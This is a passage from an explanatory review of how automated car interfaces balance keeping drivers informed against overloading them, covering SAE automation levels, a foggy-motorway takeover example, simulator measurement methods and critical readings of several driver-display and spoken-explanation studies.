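# Information overload and staying informed in automated driving interfaces

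## What the driver of a partly automated car needs to know

An automated driving interface is everything a partly self-driving car and its driver use to exchange information: the screen behind the steering wheel, the central touchscreen, images on the windscreen, lights, chimes, spoken messages and vibration. In an ordinary car these mostly report speed, fuel and faults. When the car steers and brakes for itself, they must also keep the driver informed enough to supervise the automation or take back control. Drivers may miss a failure if they know too little, but also if they get too many messages, because reading and interpreting them takes attention away from the road. This second problem, information overload, occurs when more information arrives than the driver can process in the time available, and performance or well-being suffers.

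### A motorway drive into fog

In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues put 34 people through a simulated drive that illustrates most of the problem of keeping a driver informed. The car travels along a two-lane British motorway for 20 minutes at a constant 70 mph, changing lanes and overtaking by itself, while the driver searches for targets on a tablet mounted on the centre console. Visibility varies with the fog from about a kilometre down to 91 metres. Then a stationary vehicle blocks the lane while another car passes on the right. A sound and a visual signal prompt the driver to take over seven seconds before the car would hit the stationary vehicle.

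At 70 mph a car covers about 31 metres a second, so the signal comes roughly 220 metres from the obstacle, and the fog hides everything beyond 91 metres. If the speed holds, a driver who looks up at once sees only fog for about four seconds, and the stationary vehicle appears when it is three seconds away. Until then, the driver depends on the interface for any information about the obstacle.

At any point on such a journey the interface could pass on seven kinds of information.

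| Kind of information | Example on the foggy motorway |
|---|---|
| Mode | "Automation on" |
| Current action (a how message) | "Car is braking" |
| Reason (a why message) | "Obstacle ahead" |
| Next manoeuvre | "Moving to the right-hand lane" |
| Confidence (an uncertainty display) | A gauge that falls as the fog thickens |
| Surrounding traffic | An outline of the car passing on the right |
| Remaining availability | "Automation available for 6 more minutes" |

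In *Development of an HMI Concept to Communicate the Availability*, Danner (2025) reviewed the information researchers had shown to people in automated driving experiments and found most of these items in at least one study. He found no concrete results for many of them, because the experiments that displayed them were testing something else.

### How the driver's duty changes with the level

The information a driver needs from that list depends on what the driver has to do. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineers' association SAE International, sets out the usual scale for this, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). Levels 2 and 3 matter most for the trade-off between too little information and too much.

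At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, but the person is still driving. SAE International's (2021) summary chart states, "You must constantly supervise these support features." Danner notes that a Level 2 system does not have to warn the driver of its own errors, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of automation* expects the driver to be ready "with or without warning". On the foggy motorway, a Level 2 driver should already be watching the road and should slow down if the car does not. The useful information is whatever helps the driver notice a mismatch between the road and the automation: whether it is on, what it has detected, and what it is about to do.

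At Level 3, conditional automation, the driver may look away from the road. The system does all the driving within set conditions, and the driver must take over on request. According to SAE International (2016), such a system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 3 driver who is reading a report has little use for a running account of the traffic, but does need to know roughly how long they can keep reading. When the request comes, they need to learn the state of the road very quickly. Kunze and colleagues' fog drive is a Level 3 drive.

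Some experiments use Level 4 passengers instead. A Level 4 system brings the car to a safe state by itself if nobody responds, so the person no longer has to act as a fallback, as Feierle, Danner and colleagues (2020) note in *Information Needs and Visual Attention during Urban, Highly Automated Driving*. Of their 40 simulator passengers, the 20 who had nothing else to do looked at the windscreen 76% of the time, compared with 32% for the 20 who had another activity. Both groups looked at the instrument display 6 or 7% of the time. The experts interviewed for *A Human Factors Perspective on Automated Driving* still want cars up to Level 4 to inform the driver of their capabilities and operating status. But an experiment with Level 4 passengers can only show what people look at, like or find reassuring, not whether a message would have helped them take the wheel.

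An SAE level applies to the function running at the moment, so one car may pass through several levels on one trip. Kim (2024), in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, studied drivers on real roads in such a car and found mode confusion, meaning uncertainty about which parts of the driving were theirs. In a follow-up online survey, respondents differed on what the automation keeps doing after a driver intervenes. A level also describes the role that the design expects of the driver, so a driver who ignores the road still has the same duty and is neglecting it.

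Drivers may not want all the information they need to supervise the car. Ulahannan, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *User expectations of partial driving automation capabilities*, showed 25 people an eight-minute Level 2 drive through Coventry in a simulator, paused it after each of five events and asked what information they would expect. Participants mentioned what the car had noticed and what lay ahead 174 times, and the handover of control 95 times. Fifteen wanted detail. The other ten wanted little about the driving beyond a call to take over when necessary, and one of them would rather have seen where friends were and chatted with them, although everyone had been told to monitor the car. This is a problem for Level 2, which depends on drivers checking the information these ten did not want. The study does not establish how common such drivers are, because all 25 participants were students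 or staff at one university, nobody was over 39, and they described their preferences without having to drive with the information they chose.

### Awareness, workload, trust and the decision to act

Situation awareness is the usual term for knowing what is going on around the car. Kunze and colleagues use the model that Mica Endsley, an American human factors researcher, published in 1995. It has three levels, which are unrelated to SAE's levels of automation. At the first, perception, the driver sees the stationary vehicle and the car on the right. At the second, comprehension, the driver understands that the lane is blocked and the way round is occupied. At the third, projection, the driver anticipates that the other car will soon pass and leave the right-hand lane free. A driver can fail at any of these levels, for instance by seeing the other car without realising that it is about to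 draw level.

Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that the current tasks take up. On the motorway, the tablet search takes up a good part of that capacity, and every glance up at the fog takes up more. People who drove the scenario told Kunze and colleagues that they found it mentally demanding to combine a visual task with regular checks of the road.

Trust calibration is the match between how much a driver trusts the automation and how reliable it is. According to Kim, overtrust leads to misuse and sometimes to fatal accidents, while undertrust leads people to reject the technology. Kunze and colleagues add resolution, a concept from John Lee and Katrina See, which is how finely trust follows changes in the automation's capability. A driver who trusts the car 90% in both clear air and thick fog has poor resolution, even if 90% is right on average. A display that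 raises trust therefore helps only if the automation is more reliable than the driver believed.

A takeover request is a signal from the car that the driver must resume driving. SAE International's *Automated driving* uses SAE's older term, "request to intervene", and defines it as a notification that the driver should promptly begin or resume the driving task. The time budget is how long the driver has to act after that signal. In the fog, it is at most seven seconds.

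In an intervention, the driver brakes, steers or switches the automation off on their own judgement, without a request from the car. Suppose the fog drive were at Level 2 and the driver glimpsed hazard lights ahead. Braking at once would be an intervention, and leaving the car to respond would be deferring. Whether deferring is wise depends on whether the automation has also detected the vehicle, which the driver may have no means of knowing. If the car is already slowing down, deferring is sensible and grabbing the wheel could make things worse. Kim notes that human factors research on automated vehicles has focused more on takeover requests, and unprompted decisions have had less study.

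### Informedness and overload are separate quantities

A driver can be poorly informed and overloaded at the same time. A well-informed driver knows what the car is doing, why, how reliably it is doing it, and what the surrounding traffic requires. Overload occurs when incoming messages demand more time and capacity than the driver has to process them. Suppose a takeover request in fog arrives with the speed limit, a route instruction, a confidence percentage and a map of nearby vehicles, but leaves out the one fact that matters, which is that the object ahead is standing still. Showing the words "stationary vehicle" instead of the additional information would leave the driver better informed and less busy.

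More information can also increase both drivers' understanding of the traffic and their effort. In the fog experiment, drivers with an uncertainty display correctly answered more questions about the traffic and reported more effort.

The trade-off therefore applies to each message at the moment it appears. Noticing, reading and interpreting a message takes attention, which is harder to spare when time is short or the driver's eyes are busy elsewhere. The benefit is how much the message improves the driver's knowledge of something that bears on the next decision. Even a true and interesting message has no safety benefit if the driver would do the same without it, though it may make the ride more comfortable.

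### How a simulator study measures all this

Most of the evidence comes from driving simulators. Kunze and colleagues used a stationary mock-up of a Land Rover cockpit facing three projection screens, and Ulahannan and colleagues put a Range Rover cabin inside a 360-degree screen. Simulators let researchers present every participant with the same fog and the same obstacle without risking a real crash. Typically, one group drives with the display under study and another without it, and the researchers test whether the groups differ by more than chance would explain.

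The artificial test conditions limit how well these results apply to ordinary driving. Kunze and colleagues' participants first spent 30 to 40 minutes practising, including emergency manoeuvres, and were told that the automation could fail. It failed once in a 20-minute drive, which the researchers acknowledge is far more often than in real cars. People who have just practised for emergencies are probably readier for one than a commuter who has gone months without one. In Ulahannan and colleagues' study, eight of the 25 participants felt nauseous at first, though all of them finished.

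The standard measure of workload is the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Kunze and colleagues gave it to participants after the drive, with seven-point scales, so each rating had to cover 20 minutes. The high scores for time pressure seem to have come largely from the few seconds of the emergency. The researchers measured trust during the drive, by asking people how much, as a percentage, they currently trusted the system to drive safely.

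Situation awareness is harder to measure, since people are poor judges of what they have failed to notice. In the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT), researchers stop the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the driver about the traffic. Kunze and colleagues froze the drive halfway through, in a copy of the later takeover scene without the stationary vehicle, so that the test would not spoil the takeover. Because an interruption can disturb heart rate, trust and gaze, they let the drive run for a while before measuring again.

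Eye trackers supply two figures for gaze. If a driver makes *n* glances at the road and instruments during a period of *T* seconds, and the glances last *t*₁ to *t*ₙ seconds, then

monitoring frequency = *n* / *T*

monitoring ratio = (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ) / *T*

Ten glances of 0.8 seconds in 40 seconds give a glance frequency of 0.25 per second and a glance ratio, the share of time spent looking, of 20%. One eight-second stare in the same period gives the same ratio but a tenth of the frequency, so it helps to use both. Neither measures whether the driver took in what was there.

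Researchers use heart rate as a sign of stress, but it is not very sensitive. In the fog study, it rose by only about one beat per minute between the 20 seconds before the takeover request and the 20 seconds after it. Other researchers record pupil size because pupils widen with mental effort, but they also widen in dim light, which makes the measurements hard to interpret when the brightness changes during a drive.

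The remaining measures concern the takeover itself. Reaction time, or time to takeover, runs from the request to the first movement of the wheel or a pedal. Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. Researchers usually report the lowest value reached, since a small minimum means a near miss. The two measures can give different results. In Kunze and colleagues' study, the groups reacted about equally fast, but one kept a clearly larger margin from the stationary vehicle, presumably because reacting quickly helps little until the driver knows which way to steer.

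Reaction time cannot measure a driver's decision to let the car act, because the driver makes no input to time. Researchers studying that decision have to count how many drivers intervened and how many did not, and they need to know what the automation would have done without intervention.

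## How the amount of information helps or burdens the driver

Before a message can help, the driver has to notice it, understand it, match it to the road and decide how to respond, and each step takes time and attention. But cutting messages can also cause problems, because people who have had little to do for a long time may react slowly when they have to take over.

### From the signal to the response

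Suppose the words "Obstacle ahead" appear behind the steering wheel during the drive into fog. The driver, who is searching for targets on the tablet, first has to notice the message. Silent text at the edge of vision is easy to miss, so designers usually add a sound to anything urgent. The driver then looks across and reads the words or recognises a symbol, which is faster if they have seen it before. Next they have to work out which lane the obstacle is in, how far away it is, and whether the next lane is free, none of which they can see straight away in fog. Finally they choose whether to brake or steer, and act.

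A driver can go wrong at any of these steps, for instance by hearing the chime without knowing what it refers to, or by reading the message and then looking in the wrong lane. Detail that helps with one step may slow another. "Stationary vehicle in your lane, 200 metres" makes the obstacle easier to find than "Obstacle ahead", but takes longer to read.

For a message on a screen, the easiest cost to calculate is the distance the car covers while the driver's eyes are off the road:

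distance (m) = speed (km/h) × glance time (s) / 3.6

At 100 km/h, a car travels about 42 metres, or roughly nine car lengths, during a 1.5-second glance. At the 70 mph of the fog drive, it travels 47 metres, which is half the distance the driver can see in the thickest fog. The glance also takes about a fifth of the seven-second time budget. A driver who glances twice, once to read the message and once to check it, uses more than two-fifths of that time.

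While the automation is working properly, the distance the car travels during a driver's glance away from the road does no harm, because the car keeps steering and braking. That distance matters when the car misses a change. The same glance is therefore riskier at Level 2, where the driver is the safeguard, than during an undisturbed stretch at Level 3.

Speech leaves the eyes free, but it is slow, and a listener cannot skim it or go back to it. Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, wrote announcements for a driverless car, including one of 23 words about the next section of road and its expected traffic. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, that announcement lasts about nine seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 250 metres. If a takeover request in the fog were that long, the time budget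 would run out before it ended.

Some messages take less attention than they save, usually because they replace a search. In *You Shall Not Pass* (Bauske and Fleig, 2025), people drove manually on simulated country roads and saw a symbol whenever the view ahead was too short for safe overtaking. One driver said the symbol meant looking less, because otherwise "you're always looking for an overtaking opportunity". Seeing the symbol took only a moment, and it replaced a judgement the driver would otherwise have made repeatedly.

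### Two theories of limited attention

The psychologist Christopher Wickens developed multiple resource theory to explain why people can do some pairs of tasks together and not others. In his account, attention consists of several partly separate pools of capacity. Seeing and hearing use different pools, as do handling words and handling positions in space, and taking in information and responding. Two tasks interfere more if they need the same pools at the same time, and if either is difficult.

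Reading a text message while watching the road makes two demands on the eyes, whereas hearing the message makes only one. But a spoken message still competes with a report the driver is reading, because both require processing words. Any message the driver has to think about also competes with their other thoughts. The number of messages alone is therefore a poor guide to the burden. A spoken warning may add very little burden on a quiet stretch of road, but the same warning may go unheard during a phone call.

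Multiple resource theory explains overload, but if its pools have a fixed size, a driver with little to do should have more capacity to spare for an emergency. In *Malleable Attentional Resources Theory* (2002), Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed instead that capacity shrinks when a task demands little, so a sudden rise in demand can overwhelm a person who would normally cope. To test this, they gave drivers in a simulator a side task and divided the number of correct answers by the time spent looking at it. As automation took over more of the driving, drivers got fewer correct answers per second of looking, and Young and Stanton interpreted this as a loss of capacity.

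To illustrate how the theories differ, suppose a driver has 100 units of capacity and a takeover needs 80. If capacity is fixed, the driver can cope no matter how quiet the drive has been. But if 20 quiet minutes reduce capacity to 70 units, the same takeover overloads the driver.

The evidence for shrinking capacity is indirect, because the side-task score would also fall if bored drivers had as much capacity as before but made less effort. Under either explanation, a long stretch with nothing to do may leave the driver poorly prepared for a sudden demand, so the practical risk for an interface designer is much the same. Together, the two theories predict that drivers do worst when demand is very low or very high, but they don't specify how many messages would keep demand between those extremes.

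A related problem is being out of the loop, which means a person has stopped following what an automated system is doing. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in 1995 using a navigation task with computer advice. When the computer failed, people who had left more of the task to it took longer to decide and had understood less of the situation. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to people passively watching the result instead of actively working it out.

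Underload and being out of the loop often occur together, but a driver can have one without the other. A Level 3 driver absorbed in reading a report is mentally busy but does not know what the traffic is doing. Filling a screen with trivia is a poor remedy for underload because it may keep the driver alert while drawing their attention away from the road they are supposed to monitor.

### Where drivers look

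The burden of looking at a display depends on when drivers look at it. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, recorded the gaze of 34 people in a Level 3 simulator built around a Peugeot 308. The route ran through countryside, suburbs and motorway, with roadworks and a traffic jam, and control passed between driver and car several times. A ten-inch tablet showed the road type, the speed limit, coming events, whether automation was available, and how well the car perceived its surroundings (excellent, medium or poor). Participants had no task unrelated to driving.

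The researchers counted fixations, moments when the gaze rests in one place. The tablet's share of all fixations was about 1.75 times as large in automated driving as in manual driving, and about nine times as large during takeovers, when control was being exchanged. The road scene's share was similar in manual and automated driving, but about a third lower during takeovers than in automated driving. So drivers looked at the tablet most when they also needed to check the traffic. Some of this was unavoidable, because the tablet displayed the instructions and the button for exchanging control. But any superfluous text on such a screen does the most harm during a takeover.

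These figures come from the study's tables, which conflict with its written summary in places. For example, Cai and colleagues write that drivers paid more attention to the speedometer during automated driving, but in their tables the speedometer's share of fixations is about a third of its share during manual driving.

Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers with non-driving tasks directed 75.4% of their gaze to the road in manual driving and 41.2% in automated driving. After a takeover request, the share of gaze on the instruments rose briefly to 40%.

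### Workload, stress, anxiety and annoyance

People may describe a driver as overloaded when they mean any of four different states.

| State | What it is | Example in the fog | Common measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | The share of mental capacity in use | Searching the tablet while checking the road | NASA-TLX, pupil size, performance on a side task |
| Stress | Strain when demands seem greater than one's ability to cope | The seconds after the takeover request | Heart rate, sweating |
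| Anxiety | Worry about something that may happen | Wondering whether the car has detected the vehicle on the right | Ratings from calm to anxious |
| Annoyance | Irritation at an unwanted message | A fifth reminder that visibility is poor | Ratings, or whether the driver switches the message off |

A message may reduce one burden, such as effort, and increase another, such as anxiety or annoyance. A sighted participant told Colley and colleagues that sounds announcing pedestrians made them more anxious, because any delay in the sound suggested that the car had not seen a pedestrian. Such a sound could still save a passenger the effort of watching for pedestrians. Another participant, who was visually impaired, praised the design but wanted to switch off the sightseeing announcements, which is a complaint about annoyance. Koo and colleagues found that what drivers like can also differ from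 what helps them drive. The next section describes their experiment on spoken explanations.

Measures of the same driver state can disagree, because a questionnaire sums up a whole drive while heart rate and pupil size change from second to second. A high workload score is not enough to establish information overload, because effort and awareness of the traffic can rise together, as they did for the drivers who had an uncertainty display in fog.

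### Does a richer display change how often drivers intervene?

In *From Black Box to Transparency*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared three amounts of information and recorded whether people braked. They analysed data from 29 people, whose average age was 26. Each person sat at a steering wheel and pedals, in front of two large monitors and a touchscreen, and took three simulated city rides in random order, each under three minutes long.

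In one ride, participants saw only the road. In another, a standard display on the centre screen added the speed and navigation. An enhanced display added a dashed blue line on the road that marked the car's path for the next ten metres. It also put sensor data on the centre screen: laser-scan points, camera views all round the car, and an image in which software had coloured each type of object. The researchers specified 25 km/h for overtaking. At that speed the car travels ten metres in about 1.4 seconds, so the line gave little warning of what the car would do next.

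During each ride, a vehicle in front suddenly slowed to 5 km/h and a pedestrian stepped onto a crossing. Participants did not know how many such events to expect. They could brake whenever they wanted, and the researchers counted each press and release of the pedal as one intervention.

Eleven participants (about 38%) intervened at least once without any information, and the same share did so with the standard display. Eight (27.6%) did so with the enhanced display. Li and colleagues call this drop significant in one sentence, but their tests found no reliable difference between the displays in how often, how long or how hard people braked. The *p*-value for frequency was 0.35, meaning that differences at least this large would arise about a third of the time if the display had no effect. One comparison suggested that people braked more gently with the enhanced display than with the standard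 one, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

The gap in the percentages amounts to three people. In the most favourable case, three people braked only with the standard display and nobody braked only with the enhanced one. If the display made no difference, all three changes would still go in the same direction one time in four. More than half of the participants never braked, so there were few interventions to compare. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether a richer display makes drivers intervene less.

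Even a reliable drop would have been hard to interpret. The researchers specified that the car should start braking for the pedestrian within 1.5 seconds and stay more than 1.5 metres away. If it did, the driver did not need to brake. But if the car had failed to detect the pedestrian, the same display would have discouraged the driver from preventing a collision.

The ratings and eye measurements are less useful than they first appear, because Li and colleagues report several of them in two incompatible ways.

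| Measure | One account in the paper | The other account |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Highest for the standard display (4.3 out of 5, against 3.6 for the enhanced display and 3.1 for no information) | Highest for the enhanced display |
| Pupil size | Largest with the standard display | Largest with no information |
| Effort to understand the prompts | No reliable difference | Significantly more effort with the enhanced display |

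According to the abstract, the enhanced display raised perceived usefulness by 28.5%, but no increase between the three averages in the table matches this figure. It is therefore unclear from the usefulness ratings whether people preferred the larger or the medium amount of information.

The accounts of pupil size at least agree that the pupils were smallest with the enhanced display, by 15.3% according to the abstract. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of lower mental load. But the enhanced display filled the centre screen with images, which may have made the screen brighter and so narrowed the pupils. The paper describes no control for this.

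Li and colleagues also argue that people given no information were out of the loop, because their eyes made fewer jumps within the areas under study than with the standard display. That is possible, but these people also had less to look at inside the car without a display. They braked as often as with the standard display, so their behaviour does not suggest that they had stopped paying attention.

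### Trust in a car that shows what it sees

Designers often display the car's view of its surroundings, hoping that people will trust a car when they can see it has detected the same things they have. *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving* (Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 30 people, who sat in a parked Volkswagen Passat in a garage and watched seven-minute videos of city driving on the wall in front. Each participant saw three animations, one per video, on a simulated head-up display, which makes an image appear to float beyond the windscreen. The first was a miniature model of the road with nearby objects, traffic lights and warnings. The second was a cartoon chauffeur who looked at the same things, and the third showed only the car's indicator arrows.

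Immediately after each ride, average trust on a scale from 0 to 4 was 2.9 for the miniature world, 2.7 for the chauffeur and 2.4 for the arrows, but the differences were not statistically significant. When participants compared all three after seeing them, they clearly trusted the miniature world most. They rated it higher than the arrows for safety both times. Eighteen participants chose the miniature world for their own car, six chose the chauffeur, four chose the arrows and two wanted no display.

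Comparing interfaces side by side makes people notice what each one lacks, but a car owner normally uses only one. The ratings taken after each ride therefore better indicate how much the display would change trust in daily use, and the effect in those ratings is uncertain. The same caution applies to the usefulness ratings that Li and colleagues collected, because their participants filled in the questionnaire after all three rides.

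The study also cannot show whether the extra trust was deserved. A person had driven the recorded route, and the researchers had made the animations to match the video, so the animations never omitted a cyclist or showed a shadow as an obstacle. Real perception systems make such errors. A display of what the car has detected could help a Level 2 driver by revealing that the car had missed a pedestrian, but the driver would have to compare the display with the road to notice. Uncertainty displays, covered in a later section, are meant to make the car's weaknesses easier to see.

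Haeuslschmid and colleagues report that some participants felt safer with evidence that the car understood the situation, while others felt safer with no display at all. Ulahannan and colleagues found a similar division.

### Where extra information stops helping

Colley and colleagues looked for the point at which more spoken information stops being useful. They showed 35 people, 12 of whom were blind or visually impaired, three videos of a ride in a fully driverless car. Each video lasted about six minutes and had the same dashboard. The low-information version gave only safety-relevant signals. The medium version added what the car was doing and how the journey was progressing, such as a detour round a construction site. The high-information version also pointed out landmarks and described the surroundings at the destination.

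Average trust rose from 3.10 out of 5 with low information to 3.97 with medium information, and was 3.94 with high information. Agreement that the car had communicated everything relevant followed the same pattern. Sighted participants rated the medium and high versions about equally practical, but visually impaired participants rated the high version less practical than the medium one. The researchers conclude that a medium amount reaches "information saturation".

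This is evidence that the benefits levelled off, not that participants were overloaded. Colley and colleagues write that the additional information increased cognitive cost, yet they report no effect of the amount of information on rated mental load. On average, participants even rated the situation as slightly less demanding with high information (11.7) than with low information (13.7), although no two versions differed reliably. Mental load differed clearly only between groups, with sighted people averaging 10.3 out of 20 and visually impaired people 7.1.

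The step from medium to high was also small, adding only three announcements: two about statues along the way and one about the surroundings on arrival. People may have stopped gaining trust because statues have no bearing on how well the car drives, rather than because they had heard enough. Three more announcements about hazards might have had a different effect. Each version added a new kind of information, so the study cannot separate the effect of the amount from that of the subject.

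The saturation point may be different for a driver who supervises the car. The simulated car had no steering wheel, so passengers did not have to stay ready to act, and missing an announcement had no further consequence. A supervising driver has to keep watching the road while listening and has less capacity to spare, so overload could begin at an amount of information that passengers still find pleasant. The need for information also differs, because a blind passenger may have no other way of learning why the car has stopped, while a sighted driver can often see the red light. Trust and comfort are reasonable aims for a passenger who cannot intervene, but a message that lowers trust may be useful to a supervising driver.

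According to Bauske and Fleig, Fank and colleagues compared interfaces that help trucks cooperate while overtaking each other on motorways. Trucks pass one another slowly, which leaves time to show animated traffic, speed limits and the status of other assistance systems. Even so, the researchers found that drivers accept the system only within a narrow range between too little information and too much. This finding is about acceptance, and drivers may accept an interface that does nothing for safety or reject one that would help.

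Bauske and Fleig compared a minimal display with a detailed one because of this narrow margin. Both displays warned drivers when they could not see far enough to overtake, and the detailed one also showed the distance in metres to the next opportunity. They analysed data from 19 people, who each drove 28.8 km in a virtual-reality simulator with each display and the same distance with neither. The participants drove manually, so they had less attention to spare than someone supervising an automated car would have.

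Drivers found the detailed display more distracting and said it took more attention. They rated the minimal display easier to use, at 85.0 against 78.6 on a 100-point scale. They complained in particular about the distance figure, which changed every second. Each change can draw the driver's eyes back to the display, so the burden depends on how often a message changes as well as how much it contains. Overall workload scores did not differ reliably between driving with the detailed display, with the minimal display, and with no display.

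With either display, drivers followed the vehicle in front for longer than they did without help, which suggests more patience. But once they were alongside the other vehicle and committed to passing it, neither display reliably improved how far they could see relative to the distance they needed. The detailed display therefore took more attention without measurably improving safety.

Several drivers still preferred it because knowing how far away the next opportunity was made them feel more relaxed. Because the minimal display gave no explanation, one driver felt tempted to compete with the system and overtake despite the warning. Adaptive displays, discussed in a later section, are one possible response to such differences between drivers.

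## What spoken explanations do to drivers

"Car is braking" and "Obstacle ahead" each take about a second to say, so a driver listens to either for roughly the same time. The first is a "how" message, which describes an action the driver will feel anyway, while the second is a "why" message, which directs attention to something on the road. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested whether this difference affects how people feel and how well they drive.

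### Four versions of a braking alert

The researchers recruited 64 university students aged 18 to 27, half of them women. Each sat in a cut-down Ford Mustang in front of three screens and drove a simulated 12 km course through town, suburbs and motorway. The students steered and used the pedals, but the car braked automatically when something such as debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared in its path. SAE classifies emergency braking as a Level 0 feature because it helps only for a moment. These students therefore had more to do than a driver supervising a Level 2 car.

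A voice alert came about a second before the car braked. Each student had one of four versions for the whole drive, so there were about 16 students per version.

| | With the why message | Without the why message |
|---|---|---|
| With the how message | "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" | "Car is braking" |
| Without the how message | "Obstacle ahead" | No voice alert |

This arrangement lets researchers check for an interaction, where the effect of one message depends on whether the other is present. They found one in how often drivers strayed over the edge of the road. Drivers who heard only the "how" message strayed most often, 2.81 times on average, or about once every 4 km. Those who heard both messages strayed least often, 1.06 times on average, or about once every 11 km.

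Drivers who heard only the why message, "Obstacle ahead", strayed about as often as drivers who heard no message. The abstract's claim that the why message led to better driving holds only in comparison with the how message, "Car is braking".

Koo and colleagues reported that drivers who heard both messages drove most safely but felt worst, while those who heard only the why message felt best. Drivers who heard a why message, with or without the how message, also rated the car higher on an acceptance scale than those who did not (24.32 against 21.35). The researchers recommend giving both messages when safety is critical, and suggest that the why message alone might suit other situations.

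### Overload or passivity?

Koo and colleagues attribute the bad mood of drivers who heard both messages to overload. In their view, these drivers had to take in the state of the car and the road together, and did not know which to think about first. But the researchers did not measure workload, so they could not check whether the double message took up more mental capacity. These drivers also kept to the road best, which fits poorly with the overload explanation. They may have coped by working harder and felt worse for it, or the message may have irritated them. The emotion score combined ratings of "anxious", "annoyed" and "frustrated", so it does not distinguish strain from annoyance.

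The length of the double message may also have contributed. At 150 words a minute, it takes nearly three seconds, so it was probably still playing when the car began to brake. These drivers would have heard the word "obstacle" about a second later.

The researchers suggest that drivers who heard only the how message drove poorly because it made them passive. Hearing "Car is braking" may have given them the impression that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention even to steering, which the car never did for them. But drivers who heard both messages also heard that the car was braking, and they strayed least, so passivity can explain the results only if hearing the reason cancels it out.

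The researchers also suggest that "Car is braking" left drivers wondering why, which would mean poorer situation awareness. But drivers who heard nothing weren't given a reason either, and they kept to the road about as well as those who heard "Obstacle ahead".

Knowing when drivers left the road could help separate these explanations. A passive driver would tend to drift, perhaps far from any hazard, while a driver searching for an unexplained danger might swerve just after the alert. Koo and colleagues do not report this timing, or whether drivers braked before the car did. Their data link the messages to differences in how people drove and felt, but do not establish the reason for those differences.

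### Problems with the printed numbers

The emotion scores don't match the description of the scale. Koo and colleagues write that they reversed it so that a higher score meant better feelings, but the drivers who the paper says felt worst scored 15.57, and those it says felt best scored 11.75. The researchers probably printed the scores without reversing them. If they did reverse them, drivers felt best with the double message, and the paper's conclusion about feelings is backwards.

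These figures must be sums of three ratings for emotion and four for acceptance, not averages of ratings from 1 to 10 as the paper describes them. Dividing by the number of ratings gives average negative feelings of 5.2 out of 10 with both messages and 3.9 with the why message alone, so even the unhappiest group was near the middle of the scale. The why message raised average acceptance from 5.3 to 6.1.

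The reported *p*-values are also too low. For the emotion result, the paper gives *F*(1, 60) = 5.90 and *p* < 0.001, but the correct *p* for that *F* is about 0.02. For straying off the road, it gives *F*(1, 60) = 6.92 and *p* < 0.01, but the correct *p* is slightly higher, at about 0.011. Both results are still significant at the usual 0.05 level.

A more serious weakness is that straying was the only one of six driving measures to show an effect. The messages made no reliable difference to collisions, speeding, red-light violations, missed stop signs or driving time. If the messages had no effect and the six measures were independent, at least one would still pass the 0.05 threshold about one time in four. A standard correction for six tests lowers the threshold to 0.008, which the interaction just misses. However, the gap between drivers who heard only the how message and those who heard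 both is about 1.3 times the typical spread within a group, which chance would rarely produce with 16 drivers in each. The experiment is worth repeating, but its result is too uncertain to serve as a design rule. None of the later experiments described below tests the same four versions with people driving.

### Before the action or after it

In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) varied when an automated car explained its actions. They gave 32 people four rides each in a simulated Level 4 car. Each ride lasted six to eight minutes and included three unexpected events. On one ride, the car acted without explanation. On another, a voice explained each action seven seconds in advance, for example, "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third, the explanation came within a second after the action. On the remaining ride, the voice asked for permission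 ("Unclear lane lines, reroute?"), and the car acted only if the person agreed.

People trusted the car reliably more when it explained its actions in advance than on any of the other three rides. Explanations after the event did not increase trust, and average trust across the early and late explanations was no higher than with no explanation. Each ride had its own set of events, which may account for some of the difference.

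Asking permission was less successful than the researchers expected. People rated the car that asked as less intelligent than the one that explained and then acted. But when they ranked all four rides at the end, they placed asking permission about level with the early explanation. In Haeuslschmid and colleagues' test of displays, ratings after each ride also differed from side-by-side comparisons.

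The early explanations each combined a how message with a why message, like the least popular version in the Stanford experiment. Yet neither anxiety nor workload differed reliably between the four rides, and workload averaged only 3.5 out of 20, which leaves plenty of capacity for listening. A double message is therefore not unpleasant in itself, but it may become unpleasant when the listener is also driving, or when it comes too late to finish before the car acts. The two experiments differ in both respects, so comparing them does not show which matters more.

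Du and colleagues also did not find the drop in anxiety that Koo's group reported in 2016 for alerts given before the car acted. They suggest that people in the earlier study were more anxious to begin with because they were partly in control of a car that could brake unexpectedly.

In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues (2025) tried to find the shortest useful warning time. They had 17 people play a computer game in which the name of a colour told them which coins to collect. Players took 2.58 seconds on average to act on the word, and the researchers suggest giving a simple cue about three seconds in advance. In the thickest fog of the motorway drive, the driver has about that long between seeing the stationary vehicle and reaching it.

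Three seconds is a rough guide at best. Some responses took longer than the average, and nobody was driving. The coins also appeared at random, so participants may have spent part of the measured time waiting for one of the right colour. But if the figure is approximately right, a driver with one second's notice could seldom act on the words before the car braked. The messages in Koo and colleagues' experiment probably affected how drivers understood and responded to braking that had already begun.

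### Hearing and seeing the same explanation

A double message may also be easier to follow if part of it is visible. Kaufman, Costa and Kimani tested this with 41 licensed drivers who had never learned to race (*Learning Racing From an AI Coach*, 2024). The participants drove a simulated racetrack, watched the car drive four laps by itself, and then drove again. All but a control group received instructions on two of the four laps, for about eight minutes in total.

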